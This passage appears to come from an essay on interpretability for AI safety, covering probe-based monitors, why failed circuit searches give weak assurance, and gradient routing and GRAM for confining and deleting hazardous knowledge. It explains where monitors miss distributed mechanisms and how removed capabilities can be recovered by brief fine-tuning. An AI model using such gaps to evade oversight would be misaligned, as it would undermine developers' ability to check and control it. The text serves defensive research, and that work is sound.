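A monitor can avoid some of these problems by reading many units together. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations, like those that Guo and colleagues used to find the lookup step. A probe can detect a signal spread over thousands of neurons, so it can work even when the computation is distributed. If the probe reads the residual stream after both A and B have written their result there, it can detect either one.

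A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, attention heads other than those where truthfulness was easiest to read could also control it, and truthfulness was hard to read from some of the heads that controlled it best. They conclude that localizing a behaviour by editing provides no way to monitor it, since changes in unrelated places can alter the behaviour.

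This objection is strongest when the model changes after someone has built the monitor. In a fixed model, an alarm on A can be useful as long as A is active whenever the answer appears, even if an edit elsewhere could have produced the same answer. But developers often keep training their models. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines the pitfalls of relying on a fixed localization during such training. It finds that gradient-based methods have some ability to pick out components that will matter after the update. A developer would still need to recheck the monitor on the new model.

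### Certifying that a mechanism is absent

An unsuccessful search is only reassuring if the search would probably have found the mechanism. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and a search finds nothing. If the search would have found the mechanism 90% of the time, the chance drops to about 2%. If it would have found it half the time, the chance is still 11%. A search for small circuits might find a distributed mechanism only 5% of the time, which would leave the chance at 19%.

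Nobody knows these detection rates for ordinary language models, and the results on planted circuits are not encouraging. Agreement between methods can't replace a known detection rate. Boglioni and colleagues point out that testing a localization method against the parts selected by an attribution method is circular, because it only measures whether the two agree. Two methods that find nothing could both be missing the same mechanism.

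Single ablations miss circuits A and B. A search over pairs of edges could reveal them, but GPT-2 small alone has about 528 million pairs, and that search could still miss three interchangeable circuits.

A developer can also test whether a capability is absent without looking for a circuit. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) briefly fine-tuned each of their models on a small fixed sample from the domain they had removed, and measured how much of the capability returned. They compared the results with models that had never trained on that domain. A model that regains the capability much faster than those models learn it probably still contained the knowledge.

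This comparison doesn't depend on where the model stores the knowledge, so none of the five explanations affects it. The test is limited, however, because the developer has to know which capability to look for, and because even a model never trained on the data will partly acquire that capability with enough further training. Training such a model is also expensive, which limits how many capabilities a developer could check.

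### Putting a capability in one place during training

Developers can avoid having to search for a capability by deciding in advance where a model stores it. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed *gradient routing*, which does this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version in *Beyond Data Filtering* and used it to confine biology knowledge to chosen parts of a model trained on Wikipedia.

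The method reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer. Text confidently labeled as biology can update only this reserved part. Some text on other subjects runs through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to work without it. The remaining text, including text with uncertain labels, trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

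Restoring the knowledge to the level of an ordinary model then took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU, a method that removes knowledge after training. A model trained without any articles labelled as biology needed 85 million. Confinement also increased the computation needed to learn general knowledge by about 6%.

The main threat to confinement is that the rest of the network learns its own copy of the capability, which could happen if some biology articles have the wrong label or none. To see how often this happens, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories and reserved part of each model for Spanish. Unlabeled Spanish text still mainly updated the reserved part, plausibly because that part already handled Spanish and could improve more easily on new examples. Leakage into the rest of the network fell as the models grew from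 8 to 64 million parameters, although all of these models are very small.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several capabilities at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each MLP block, one for each category of knowledge. The output of the enlarged block is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the main block, the other $E_i$ are the added modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The main block is always on. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module always learns from the text, while the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time.

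In one experiment, researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off removed its capability about as well as leaving the corresponding data out of training, and using several modules together didn't reduce performance. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. GRAM's results were also close to those of data filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

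"Removed" here means that the model did about as well as one never trained on the data, and such a model can still do fairly well. In an experiment on children's stories, a model's score was the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, the GRAM model scored 0.61 on those stories, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without them. Most of the remaining performance presumably came from general skill at predicting stories.

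If virology knowledge is confined to one module, it largely doesn't matter whether the computation is distributed within that module. The knowledge could depend on every neuron there, and search methods might never find a small circuit for it, but the developer can still delete the whole module.

How widely a capability is spread through a network matters more when the capability shares structure with knowledge that the developer wants to keep. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, measured the harm from such sharing. They trained six models on Wikipedia, varying the share of training steps that used Shilov and colleagues' method from 0% to 100%. The more they used the method, the more clearly the models' activations on biology articles separated from those on other articles. They left the reserved part in place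 and applied three ordinary unlearning methods to every model.

With two of the unlearning methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated model for the same amount of forgetting. With the third, the loss was smaller by a factor of only 1.3, which was within the margin of error. The routing may have changed the models in other ways. Still, the data and unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so the experiment is good evidence that removing a capability damages other knowledge more when that capability shares structure with others.

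Moving a capability after a model has learned it is harder, because the original copy already exists. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. Training on hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts. Training on general text uses and updates only the original experts, so the hazardous knowledge in them should gradually decay. This method builds circuit B in the removable experts and relies on circuit A fading from the original ones. If A survives, deleting the removable experts will leave the model with a working circuit.

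### What laboratories rely on

Laboratories have set different goals for interpretability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal close to certification in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and compared the eventual aim to a brain scan. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a more modest approach in December 2025, shifting from trying to reverse-engineer networks as fully as possible to working on particular safety problems where it could measure its progress.

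The explanations above matter more for some of these plans than for others. A scan for any problem must detect a high proportion of mechanisms that nobody has described beforehand, and distributed computation or poorly chosen units could prevent this. A team working on one problem can use a probe or a steering direction if it performs well, and drop it if something simpler does better. Hendrycks and Hiscott's case for studying networks through higher-level patterns is a stronger argument against the general scan than against work on a single problem.

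Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes protecting against misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests and by using classifiers to screen their inputs and outputs. Neither safeguard depends on finding a circuit, but both leave the dual-use knowledge in the model. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure that it will. The company also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either GRAM or data filtering to separate them cleanly.

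### Uses for a partial circuit

A circuit doesn't have to be complete or unique to be useful. Li and Subramani still think circuit discovery can be worthwhile if researchers are more careful about what they claim from it. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) takes a similar view of unlearning. The paper ran its localization procedure four times for each model on hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Runs on the same subject generally agreed more with each other than with runs on a different subject, but they did not match exactly. The unlearning method therefore relies on regions that repeatedly score highly, so it doesn't need to find the same circuit every time.

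Partial circuits can also help developers find failures. The bracket-counting circuit led to a correct prediction about very long lists, which would have been just as useful if the model had a second circuit for counting brackets on other prompts. Similarly, a developer who found circuit A could learn that a model has a hazardous capability and which prompts bring it out. The developer could then test those prompts, add a monitor, or withhold the model without knowing about B. They would need to rule out B only to claim that deleting A had made the model safe.
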